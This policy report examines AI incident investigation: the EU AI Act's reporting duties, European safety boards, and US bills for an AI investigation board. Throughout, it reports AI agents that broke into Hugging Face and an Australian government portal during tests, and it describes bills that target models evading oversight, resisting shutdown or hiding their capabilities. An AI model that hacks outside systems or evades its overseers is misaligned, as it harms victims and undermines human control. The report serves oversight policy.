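| Organization | What failed | Explanation so far |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Its email service, for most of a day | A defect from a July fix, a surge in traffic, and nearly 14 percent of capacity already offline |
| FAA | Communications at 17 of its 22 centers for high-altitude and long-distance traffic, which led to a nationwide halt in departures | Two sites flooded the network with data, one of them a site where a contractor had been installing a router |
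| JPMorgan Chase | Online banking, with delays at other large banks | A software bug |
| NSA | Its classified internal network | Routine maintenance |

Airlines and other operators canceled about 12,500 flights after the FAA's failure, though not all because of it. The FAA is investigating with L3Harris, the contractor that was installing the router. Microsoft wrote its own report, and the NSA issued a brief statement. As Hanson points out, no federal agency has published an account that examines the failures together.

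Paul Rosenzweig, a former DHS official, made the same complaint on November 20. He had discussed an NTSB-style board for computer safety in 2018, according to R Street Institute's *The next step in federal cybersecurity?*. In *Quo iisti CSRB?*, Rosenzweig (2026) called the organizations' explanations self-serving, though perhaps accurate. He wanted an independent board to determine whether the outages were connected and whether AI had played a part.

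Officials found no evidence of a cyberattack, but some suspect that AI contributed indirectly. AI tools now find security flaws very quickly, so organizations have to install fixes faster, and a rushed fix can break something else. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia and other Democrats in Congress favored this explanation, as Starks reports in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026). Administration officials told a House committee that the pace of fixes had increased but did not attribute the increase to flaws found by AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified that the outages were unrelated.

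The published evidence for the theory is thin. Microsoft's defect did come from a fix, but the company had installed it four months earlier. A Microsoft executive also denied that "AI tooling" had caused the outage, but that doesn't settle whether AI had found the problem the July fix was meant to solve. The FAA's trouble arose during work on a router, and the NSA blamed maintenance. In *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026), the research chief of Downdetector, which collects users' reports of outages, called the cluster "a bit of a coincidence." To test the theory, an investigator would need to know why each organization changed its systems and whether it shortened its usual tests to do so.

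Rosenzweig concluded that the public will now "never really know," but the old board might not have found out either. It never reviewed an accidental outage. It had the chance in July 2024, when a faulty CrowdStrike update disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, but its next case was Salt Typhoon. The board could not have forced JPMorgan Chase to cooperate, and one of its members was an NSA official who might have helped to judge the NSA's own failure.

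Even if rushed fixes for AI-discovered flaws did cause the outages, the main question would be how people had tested those fixes, not why an AI system had misbehaved. The board never had to rerun a model or work out how training had shaped a model's behavior, and most of the board's members were experts in computer security. They would have been well qualified to trace how OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, but perhaps not to explain why the agents tried. The board had been empty for 18 months by the time of that break-in.

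## How Europe and other countries assign the task

The European Union, the Netherlands, Finland and Britain have each settled in advance some questions that the United States has left open. The EU's AI Act requires companies to investigate serious incidents themselves and report them to a regulator. The Netherlands and Finland have permanent bodies that can investigate accidents in almost any field. Britain has created an investigator for health care in England and has legislated for another to examine self-driving car crashes.

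### The company investigates first

Article 73 of the AI Act covers systems that the act classes as high-risk, such as AI that screens job applicants, assesses borrowers or keeps a regulated product safe. A serious incident is one that leads to a death, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment.

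The European Commission's *Article 73*, the official text as amended to July 2026, requires the provider (usually the developer) to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. This national regulator checks whether products comply with EU law. If it is unclear where an incident involving an online service happened, the Commission's draft guidance points to the business address of the organization using the system, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. The AI Office, a unit of the Commission, takes over from the national authorities if one company developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. *Article 75* makes exceptions, including for regulated products.

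The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did. It must do so within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, or two days for critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement," which harms people in several countries. A provider can't report an incident it never hears about, the same weakness that delayed Ford's crash reports. The act partly addresses this by requiring organizations that use a high-risk system, such as banks or employers, to tell the provider about any serious incident they identify.

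Article 73 is broader than most American reporting rules because it includes fundamental rights. The Commission's draft guidance includes the example of credit scoring that excludes people whose names come from certain regions, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. But only large-scale interference with these rights counts under the guidance, so one woman's puzzling credit limit would not qualify.

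After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects the evidence less than the NTSB's control over testing does, because the provider does not need the authorities' permission.

The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures, which can include a recall, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*. Article 74 also entitles it to the system's documentation and the provider's training and testing data. It can demand the source code if it can't tell from these whether the system complies with the act. Few of the American agencies in the earlier cases could get all of this without a subpoena or a lawsuit.

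The authority uses this access to decide whether the system is legal and safe to leave on the market, so its work is an enforcement investigation. The article does not require the authority to check the provider's explanation of the cause or to publish an explanation. But the authority must notify the Commission of every serious incident, so the Commission should be able to see whether the same product has failed in several countries.

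### Medical devices, cars and the new dates

The AI Act mostly relies on existing safety rules for products that have them. If AI in a medical device injures a patient, the manufacturer reports it under the EU's device regulation, which has similar deadlines to the AI Act. Article 73 then applies only to breaches of fundamental rights. A European counterpart of the Epic Sepsis Model would probably count as a medical device, but someone would still have to notice that it had failed to warn of sepsis.

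The act leaves cars almost entirely to the EU's vehicle approval rules, so a crash like those involving BlueCruise would not trigger a report under Article 73.

The EU also postponed much of the high-risk regime in 2026. It was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The main obligations now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or lending software, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products.

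SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* identifies the postponed part of the act as sections 1 to 3 of chapter III. The reporting duty in Article 73 is outside those sections, but they contain the test for whether a system is high-risk. Until that test applies, the duty covers practically no systems.

### The duty on powerful models

A general chatbot is usually not a high-risk system, but the model behind it may fall under Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk." A model is presumed to pose such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must report relevant information about serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay." The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026.

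Article 55 sets no reporting deadline in days and does not expressly require the provider to find the cause. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, is more specific. Signatories have two days to report an incident involving critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. They also commit to analysing the root cause and submitting a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

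The provider still decides whether an incident is serious enough to report. OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in at Hugging Face. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* revealed in September that the company had not reported an incident in May, when its agents used RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers had discovered the activity and alleged that the agents tried to exploit a recently found flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation.

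*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) says the act required the missing report. Euractiv is more cautious, noting that the law does not make clear how severe an incident must be to require a report. That caution seems right, since the dispute is partly about what the agents were trying to do. Still, the AI Office could judge that better if it had received a report in May. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

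Companies may also hesitate to report because the body that receives the report can fine them. Filing the Commission's form is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but Article 55 does not stop the Commission from using the information in an enforcement case.

### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission first used its new powers in August 2026, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about agents that broke into outside organizations during tests that summer. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human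 direction’* (2026).

According to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions are good for spotting a pattern, particularly the first, because outsiders can't count incidents that a company has not disclosed.

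Bloomberg expects formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). In a formal case, the Commission could evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it could demand access to the source code. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

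The companies' best defense may be that the act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity." Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that an unnamed Commission official accepted that the AI Office would not police the testing phase but argued that the act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

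The comparison explains why regulators want jurisdiction, but it doesn't show that the law gives it to them. The AI Act is a product law, as the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori told Soares, and is built around the moment when a company puts something on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the act uses that phrase for a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape doesn't fit that description well.

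The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development," as well as from its sale and use. The Commission told Soares that these duties run from the start of a model's main training until its retirement. Andrš (2026) likewise argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the act may cover models a company never releases.

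The exemption for pre-market testing could apply differently to the two models in the Hugging Face case. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the European market in July, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that everything the model did was pre-market testing. The exemption is a much stronger defense for the unreleased research model.

Even if the Commission wins that argument, its most drastic remedies may not suit the problem. It can restrict or recall a model, but a recall has little effect if nobody can buy the model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could also say it had shut down the model and moved to another. He suggested that regulators could restrict models' internet access until the provider fixes the safety problem. The Commission could also fine a company for poor risk assessment without explaining why the company's agents attacked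 anyone, because the act does not require the Commission to publish the cause of an attack.

### The Dutch Safety Board and the Citrix flaw

The Dutch Safety Board works more like the NTSB but has a much broader remit. The Netherlands set it up in 2005, after a fireworks explosion in Enschede and a café fire in Volendam killed 37 people in total. A Kingdom Act lets it investigate the causes of accidents and near accidents in almost any sector. It must investigate some, including serious aviation accidents, but otherwise it largely chooses its own cases.

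The Dutch board's investigators can enter sites, demand documents and question witnesses, who have a legal duty to cooperate. Courts may not use statements made to the board, or its reports, as evidence in criminal, civil or disciplinary cases. American law protects crash witnesses less because it bars only the NTSB's own report from damages suits. The Dutch board publishes its findings and recommendations but, like the NTSB, cannot impose them. Public bodies have six months to respond to a recommendation, and other recipients have a year.

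In December 2021 the board published an investigation of a software failure that involved no crash. Two years earlier Citrix, an American company, had disclosed a serious flaw in products that many Dutch organizations used for remote work. Citrix had no permanent fix yet and recommended a temporary one. In January 2020, attackers began exploiting the flaw. A hospital in Leeuwarden cut its connections to the outside world, and the government's National Cyber Security Centre advised organizations to consider switching off their Citrix servers. Many civil servants could then no longer work from home. Citrix released its first permanent fixes on January 19, more than a month after it announced the flaw.

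The board found that organizations had remained exposed for so long in large part because of how warnings were distributed. The cybersecurity center was responsible for the central government and providers of vital services, and the law limited what it could tell anyone else. Many other organizations depended for warnings on intermediaries or on volunteers who scanned the internet for vulnerable servers. An enforcement agency might have missed this cause, because the center was following the law when it withheld the warnings.

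The board recommended that the government warn all potential victims, whether or not they had asked. A change to Dutch law in December 2022 let the center share such information more widely. The board also wanted European rules that would make software manufacturers responsible for the safety of their products. The EU adopted a law along those lines, the Cyber Resilience Act, in 2024, though there had also been other pressure for one.

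The board could require a Dutch ministry, the cybersecurity center or a Dutch hospital to hand over records and answer questions. It depended much more on voluntary help from the manufacturer, Citrix, because the company is based in Florida, where a demand under Dutch law has little force. A Dutch investigation of an American AI model would face the same limit, and the most important records would be abroad.

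In 2019 the board also published a study of driver-assistance systems, which found that safety had received too little attention as manufacturers introduced them. The board could therefore apply what it learned about software updates in cars to software in a hospital or an office, which no American investigator has the authority to do.

### Finland's wider definition of an accident

Finland's Safety Investigation Authority is attached to the Ministry of Justice. Under the Safety Investigation Act of 2011, it investigates aviation, rail and maritime accidents and major accidents of any kind. The law also covers "exceptional events" that cause deaths or threaten basic functions of society, even if they are not accidents. Earlier Finnish inquiries of this type had examined school shootings. Investigations aim to improve safety, not to assign legal responsibility. The authority keeps a small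 permanent staff and brings in outside experts for particular cases.

This remit is broad enough that the authority investigated a data breach in Helsinki, although nobody had been physically hurt. In spring 2024 an intruder broke into the network of the city's education division and reached the personal data of more than 100,000 people, including pupils, parents and city employees. The intruder used a flaw in a remote access system, and the city had not installed the available fix. The authority published its report in 2025.

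The authority's ability to bring in experts matters for AI because a standing body that can hire a language model specialist within days does not need to keep one on staff. But it would have to find someone who did not already work for the company under investigation, and few people who understand the most advanced models are independent of the companies that build them.

### Britain's inspectors for cars and health care

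Britain has long had separate investigators for aviation, shipping and railways. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for a similar body for self-driving vehicles. Its inspectors' job is to identify and reduce the vehicles' risks, not to establish blame or liability. They will be able to demand information, enter premises and seize evidence, and obstructing them will be an offense.

These inspectors would examine incidents involving vehicles that the government has authorized as self-driving. Ford has offered BlueCruise on British motorways since 2023, but it only partly automates driving, so the inspectors would not normally have jurisdiction over a crash like the one in San Antonio.

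The government aimed to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027 but planned to allow small commercial pilots of driverless taxis from spring 2026, so a serious crash could happen before the inspectors are ready to investigate it. In January 2026 the government also promised a Road Safety Investigation Branch, which would look for patterns across crashes of all kinds and could help investigate those involving partial automation.

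The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) began work in October 2023 under the Health and Care Act 2022. It investigates incidents in England that have implications for patients' safety, in both National Health Service and private health care. Its investigators can enter premises, take documents and equipment, and require people to answer questions. It publishes its reports, and the organizations it makes recommendations to must reply in writing.

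HSSIB differs from other investigators in how strongly the law protects the evidence people give it. The act forbids HSSIB to disclose material such as witness statements except in limited circumstances, and even a coroner needs a High Court order to obtain it. A nurse can admit to having ignored a long series of false alarms without giving that admission to someone who later brings a case against the nurse. The drawback is that a family may learn why an error happened without seeing everything staff told investigators.

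HSSIB's predecessor investigated a case involving software, in which a four-year-old received ten times the intended dose of a blood thinner at a hospital with an electronic prescribing system. An investigator with this remit could examine why a sepsis score stayed low and whether other hospitals had the same problem, without first deciding whether the software was a medical device.

However, HSSIB may lose its independence. In July 2025 a review by the physician Penny Dash recommended moving its functions into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals, and the government accepted. The aim was to simplify a system with many patient safety bodies, which is reasonable, but the move would put the investigator inside a regulator whose own inspections may have missed the problems under investigation.

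Britain has no general duty to report AI incidents. In June 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, proposed that the government begin with failures in its own use of AI, ask regulators where the gaps were, and build a pilot database. Ministers have generally answered calls for AI-specific rules by saying that existing regulators should oversee most AI where people use it. This is reasonable for hospitals and banks, but it does not address the think tank's main objection, that some failures have no regulator to receive a report.

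### Who would have examined a harmful chatbot exchange

If a European teenager had died after conversations like those of Sewell Setzer or Adam Raine, the arrangements above would have led to quite different responses.

| Arrangement | Would it take up the case? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Probably not | A companion chatbot is not usually a high-risk system |
| EU, Article 55 | Possibly, after a report from the developer | The model must be powerful enough, and the developer must connect it to the death |
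| Dutch Safety Board | It could | It may decline, and would more likely study a pattern than one death |
| Finland's Safety Investigation Authority | Only if the event was grave enough | One death might not qualify as a major accident or an exceptional event |
| British vehicle inspectors | No | No vehicle was involved |
| HSSIB | Only if the chatbot was part of the teenager's health care | Most people use chatbots on their own |

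In England and Wales, a coroner must investigate any violent or unnatural death, including a suspected suicide, and can compel evidence. The coroner cannot determine anyone's civil or criminal liability. If the evidence shows a risk of further deaths, however, the coroner must report it to a person or organization that could act on it. The recipient has 56 days to reply, and these reports are normally public.

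A British coroner has already examined social media's role in a death. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in 2017 after seeing large amounts of online material about depression, self-harm and suicide. Executives from Meta and Pinterest gave evidence in person at her inquest in 2022. The coroner found that the material had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way." No American authority has made a comparable public finding about the deaths of Setzer or Raine.

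The inquest into Molly Russell's death took almost five years, partly because her family struggled to get data from social media companies. The Online Safety Act 2023 has since allowed Ofcom, the communications regulator, to obtain information about a dead child's online activity for a coroner, though the act did not originally cover every chatbot. Russell's coroner could look at the posts she had seen, but a chatbot case would also call for tests on the original model, and coroners have no technical staff of their own to run them.

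## Bills in Congress for an AI investigation board

Two of the bills that members of Congress introduced in 2026 would create a federal board to investigate failures involving AI. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the first in September, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents. Members of both parties introduced the second in November, during a series of computer outages. Most of the other bills would require companies to report incidents or undergo audits. None of the bills had become law by early December.

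The bills differ most in which events trigger their powers. The sponsors of most of them had hacks or the most advanced AI models in mind. Neither is involved when a car fails to brake for a stopped vehicle or a hospital program misses a case of sepsis.

### Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations

Markey introduced his bill on September 24, a day after OpenAI confirmed that its agents had broken into a statistics portal used by Services Australia. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had notified his government by emailing a general inbox (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). Markey complained that the public was learning the details of such attacks "piecemeal" from companies with little incentive to disclose their failures.

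The president would appoint the board's five members for five-year terms, with the Senate's approval, and no more than three could belong to one party. The NTSB has the same size, term length and party limit. This structure would make the board more secure than the Cyber Safety Review Board, which no statute protected and whose members all had other jobs. But after the Supreme Court's June ruling on the FTC, a president could probably remove members before their terms end.

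The board could subpoena witnesses, which neither the Cyber Safety Review Board nor METR could do. In the Hugging Face case, it could have required OpenAI's on-call staff to explain why they let the hacking test continue on June 27. To find out why the agents attacked, the board would also have needed the agents' logs and a way to run the research model that OpenAI had deactivated.

The board's staff would include engineers, malware analysts and experts in digital forensics. Like the Cyber Safety Review Board's members, they would be better at tracing an intrusion than at explaining a model's behavior. To explain that behavior, the board would need people who train language models, and it would have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

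Johnson quotes a provision under which the board would work separately from regulators and enforcement cases, "without assigning legal fault or liability." Its inquiries would therefore be safety investigations like the NTSB's. The wording might encourage engineers to speak openly, but it limits only the board's own conclusions. A separate law also protects parties to NTSB investigations by keeping the agency's reports out of damages suits. OpenAI, which California is suing, would want to know whether the state could use the board's report in court.

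The board would coordinate with the secretary of commerce, whose department includes NIST, the standards agency that helped write the October guidance on AI agents. NIST could give the board technical help, but the relationship could also become awkward because the board would look for gaps in federal oversight as well as companies' mistakes. Under another bill, companies would send their incident reports to Commerce. If the department ignored a serious report, the board would have to investigate Commerce while also coordinating with it.

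### What Markey's trigger covers

The board would review hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. Federal law generally defines federal information systems as those that an executive agency uses or operates, or that a contractor or another organization operates for it. The usual legal definition of critical infrastructure covers systems "so vital to the United States" that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health.

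Under these definitions, the breach of Services Australia would probably fall outside the main trigger. An Australian welfare agency's portal is not a US federal system, and its loss would not debilitate the United States. The developer and most of the evidence are American, but the trigger depends on whose computers the agents reached.

The Hugging Face breach is harder to classify. The government counts information technology among 16 critical infrastructure sectors, but not every company in a sector is vital to the country. A lawyer for the board could argue that losing Hugging Face's models and datasets would do serious economic damage because so many developers rely on them. OpenAI could reply that developers keep their own copies and that the agents never put the service as a whole at risk. Both arguments are plausible, so the bill may not clearly cover a breach that was part of Markey's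 reason for introducing it.

Under the bill, the board would also examine systemic weaknesses in the AI supply chain, which consists of the models, data and software that developers take from one another. Hugging Face is a central part of that chain, so the board could probably study the breach on this ground. However, such a study might not reconstruct the attack minute by minute, and a company resisting a subpoena could more easily dispute what was relevant.

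The board would also cover near misses, meaning "narrowly averted" unauthorized hacks by agents. This is one of the bill's best features, because near misses can reveal a weakness before it does damage. But a failed attack usually leaves no victim to complain, so the board would hear about most near misses only if companies reported them. The board would work better alongside a law requiring these reports.

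The headline of Markey's announcement, which Targeted News Service carried, refers to hacks "assisted by" AI. Read literally, this would include hacks by human criminals who use AI tools as well as those by agents acting without instructions. The board would then have far more potential cases and would need a principle for choosing among them, which the Cyber Safety Review Board never had.

### The bipartisan bill of November

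The second proposal, for a cyber and AI review board, became public while Microsoft, the FAA and other organizations were still explaining their November outages. The board would fill the gap left by the Cyber Safety Review Board. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on November 18 that lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for the federal government's own AI agents and closer coordination between CISA and technology providers.

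This proposal has support from both parties, which gives it an advantage over Markey's. The outages also gave lawmakers a reason to act, whatever they thought about advanced AI, because thousands of airline passengers had just missed their flights.

What such a board could investigate depends on how the law connects "cyber" and "AI." If an AI incident must also be a cyber incident, the board would succeed the old one, with AI added to its subject matter. It could examine the break-in at Hugging Face and perhaps the outages, but not a chatbot's conversations with a teenager. If AI is a separate ground for opening a case, the board could in principle examine a hospital's sepsis alerts.

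The second reading would also require different staff. Computer security specialists could find out why a router flooded the FAA's network, but they would need doctors and statisticians to help judge whether a risk score had failed.

Subpoena power matters as much as the definition. Microsoft cooperated with the old board, but a bank with a software bug or an AI developer already facing lawsuits from several states might not. Without subpoena power, a new board could end up learning mainly about companies that have little to hide.

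### Moran's reports to the Commerce Department

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June, a month before the Hugging Face breach. His office writes in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that the reporting duty would apply only to developers of the most advanced models. The Commerce Department would decide which models are powerful enough to seriously endanger the public or the country's security. Their developers would have seven days after discovering dangerous activity to report it, and could add details later.

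Reportable incidents include a model's attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, and the theft of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. They also include capabilities that could help someone attack critical infrastructure or build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, so a developer might have to report what a model can do even if nothing has happened. Such warnings could be valuable, but Commerce would have to keep them separate from reports of actual failures.

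The seven-day deadline is shorter than California's 15 days, which could have mattered in the Hugging Face case. If OpenAI had treated the takeover its responders found on July 5 as an attempt to evade oversight, and not just a software flaw, its report would have been due on July 12, while the agents were breaking into Hugging Face.

For the most serious incidents, Commerce would have 48 hours to notify congressional leaders and the chairs of the relevant committees. It could also share reports with intelligence agencies and law enforcement. Any of these recipients could investigate, but none is required, as the NTSB is, to find the cause and publish it. A victim might not learn of the report. If OpenAI had filed one about Services Australia in August, Commerce would still have had to decide whether to tell the Australian government.

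The bill would protect sensitive and classified information, as developers would insist. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that supports the bill, praised Moran for addressing such dangers without dictating how companies innovate. That restraint may be the bill's main political strength. The bill would give the government an early warning system, which would help an investigation board but not replace it.

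### The AI Kill Switch Act

Moran also joined Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, in proposing the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Their bill would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow down, suspend or shut down a dangerous model, after consulting the director of national intelligence and the commerce secretary.

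The House bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, and generally to models that took at least $100 million in computing power to develop, according to POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Possible triggers include a model that conceals its capabilities or evades a shutdown order, a loss of control, and conduct that leads to at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The death and damage thresholds are well below those in California's law. Penalties could reach $20 million a day, or 4 percent of annual AI revenue for the smallest company covered.

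Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) adds that the bill would require companies to report incidents and preserve forensic records. The preservation requirement would help investigators most, because it would give responders like OpenAI's a legal reason to copy the evidence before they delete accounts and rebuild computers.

A shutdown order could make an investigation harder if nobody is allowed to run the model afterward, as METR found in August. The department that ordered the shutdown would later have to allow controlled experiments on the model.

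The Department of Homeland Security would also be a poor choice to investigate a failure that it had been slow to stop. If a company reported on Monday that its agents were evading their controls, and the secretary waited until Friday to act, an investigator would need to examine that delay, among other things, much as the NTSB examines the FAA's decisions after a plane crash.

### Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Board

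The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from Virginia Democrat Mark Warner, would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, but the board's duties do not include investigating incidents. The board would develop ways to identify which model capabilities pose serious risks. It would also write best practices on matters such as cybersecurity and the risks posed by employees with access to AI systems.

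The board would be part of NIST. The heads of NIST, CISA, the NSA and the Commerce and Treasury departments would each choose at least one member, and the commerce secretary would add outside experts, some of them affiliated with AI companies. Members could serve a term of up to three years, renewable once.

Its conflict-of-interest rule would keep members out of decisions from which they or their employers would "directly and materially benefit." The rule might not exclude someone whose employer competes with a company under discussion, a problem that arose when the Cyber Safety Review Board examined Microsoft. This gap matters less for a board that writes general advice, but an investigating body would need a stricter rule.

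Warner's bill would separately require NIST to set up, within a year of passage, a way for organizations and academic researchers to report AI incidents voluntarily. It also provides for a public database. NIST would develop a process to give reports about the same event a single identifier, which could help when a developer and a victim each see part of it. In July, though, neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew that they were looking at the same attack, and they would not have learned this from an identifier.

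The definition of a safety incident is the broadest in any of these bills. It covers an event that "materially increases the risk" that an AI system's operation will endanger human life, health, property or the environment. The event need not involve a hack or an advanced model. The separate definition of a security incident is narrower and covers people extracting information from an AI system or manipulating it.

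The list of those who could report includes only private companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academic researchers, and does not mention individuals. The Michigan researchers who tested the Epic Sepsis Model could have used the system, but Sewell Setzer's mother would apparently have needed an organization to report for her. This omission is significant because relatives and customers were often the first to notice the failures in earlier cases, and it would be easy to correct.

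The bill would also require developers to register a frontier model, defined by its potential for serious harm, with NIST before releasing it. They would have to give the NSA access to the model at least 21 days before release, including its weights and the software needed to run it. A company that withheld access would have a week to correct the violation before facing fines of at least $100,000 a day. If the NSA kept a copy, an investigator might later be able to test the exact version that had failed. But both duties begin only when a company prepares to release a model, and OpenAI never meant to release the one that did most of the damage in July.

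In June, the House Science Committee (2026) published a substitute text for another bill, H.R. 9333, with a more cautious version of voluntary reporting. NIST would have to "seek to convene stakeholders to consider the development of a process" for reporting and tracking incidents. The stakeholders would first try to agree on common definitions, which would be useful because a database is hard to search if contributors mean different things by "incident." Companies that took part would still not have to report any incidents.

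### Audits and security standards

The most ambitious bipartisan proposal relies mainly on inspection before anything goes wrong. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Its definition of AI includes systems that perform tasks "under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight." That definition could cover many ordinary products, but the draft's outside audits are for frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models.

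Cybersecurity Dive reported that under the draft, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would review how well companies protect their model weights. NIST and the Energy Department would set up centers to test AI security. The draft would also renew a law that protects companies when they share information about computer threats. That protection could encourage a company like Hugging Face to share what it has seen, but sharing would remain voluntary.

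In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced one part of the draft as a bill, the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. A good auditor might have noticed before July that OpenAI's staff were unsure who could stop a test. But an audit covers a company's general practices, usually on a schedule, and an auditor who arrives six months after an incident may find that the people involved have moved to other jobs.

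Two later proposals would also set rules for companies. In September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, proposed security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). In November, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The act would require developers to follow published safety frameworks, disclose how they use AI to do research autonomously, and work with the government and outside researchers. Violators could face civil penalties.

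### Where the bills stand and what happens in January

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Bills it has not passed by then will lapse, and a member of the next Congress will have to reintroduce them.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Status in early December 2026 | Who would look for the cause of an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act | Markey | Introduced in September | A new board |
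| Cyber and AI review board | Members of both parties | Proposed in November | A new board |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Moran | Introduced in June | Nobody specifically; Commerce receives reports |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu and Moran | Introduced in July | Nobody specifically; companies keep records |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | Warner | Introduced in 2026 | Nobody specifically; NIST collects voluntary reports |
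| H.R. 9333 | House bill; Science Committee substitute | Substitute text from June | Nobody; NIST arranges talks on reporting |
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte and Trahan | Discussion draft from June | Nobody specifically; auditors examine companies |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte and Trahan | Introduced in July | Nobody specifically; auditors examine companies |
| Security standards for AI agents | Gottheimer and Lawler | Introduced in September | Nobody specifically |
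| SAFE AI Act | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Outline from November | Nobody specifically |

After the midterm elections, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reported that Democrats will take over the majority in January. On December 2, Democrats on the House Oversight Committee promised to investigate AI companies and propose new rules. Committees can already subpoena companies, so an inquiry into the summer's hacks could begin without any of these bills. It would be the quickest way to question OpenAI's staff in public, but the committee's leaders would decide its scope.

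Passing a law will be harder. Republicans at the hearing wanted to know first where existing laws fall short, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026). Representative Eric Burlison of Missouri warned that a rule might take two or three years to develop, by which time the technology would probably look entirely different. That is a reasonable objection to detailed technical standards but a weaker one to an investigating board, whose powers to question people and obtain records would not become outdated when a company released a new model.

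Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, told the committee that the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents "trace back to human decisions." He argued that people had designed the test environments and supervised the runs, and that the law can hold them to a standard of reasonable care. OpenAI's handling of the June warnings suggests he is right about the role of human decisions. But a court can judge whether those decisions were reasonable only after someone has established what people decided.

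Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has suggested changing the main federal hacking law to make AI developers criminally liable for their agents' attacks. Prosecutors would no longer have to prove that someone intended the break-in, but engineers who might be charged would have good reason to say nothing to a safety board, even one that assigns no blame.

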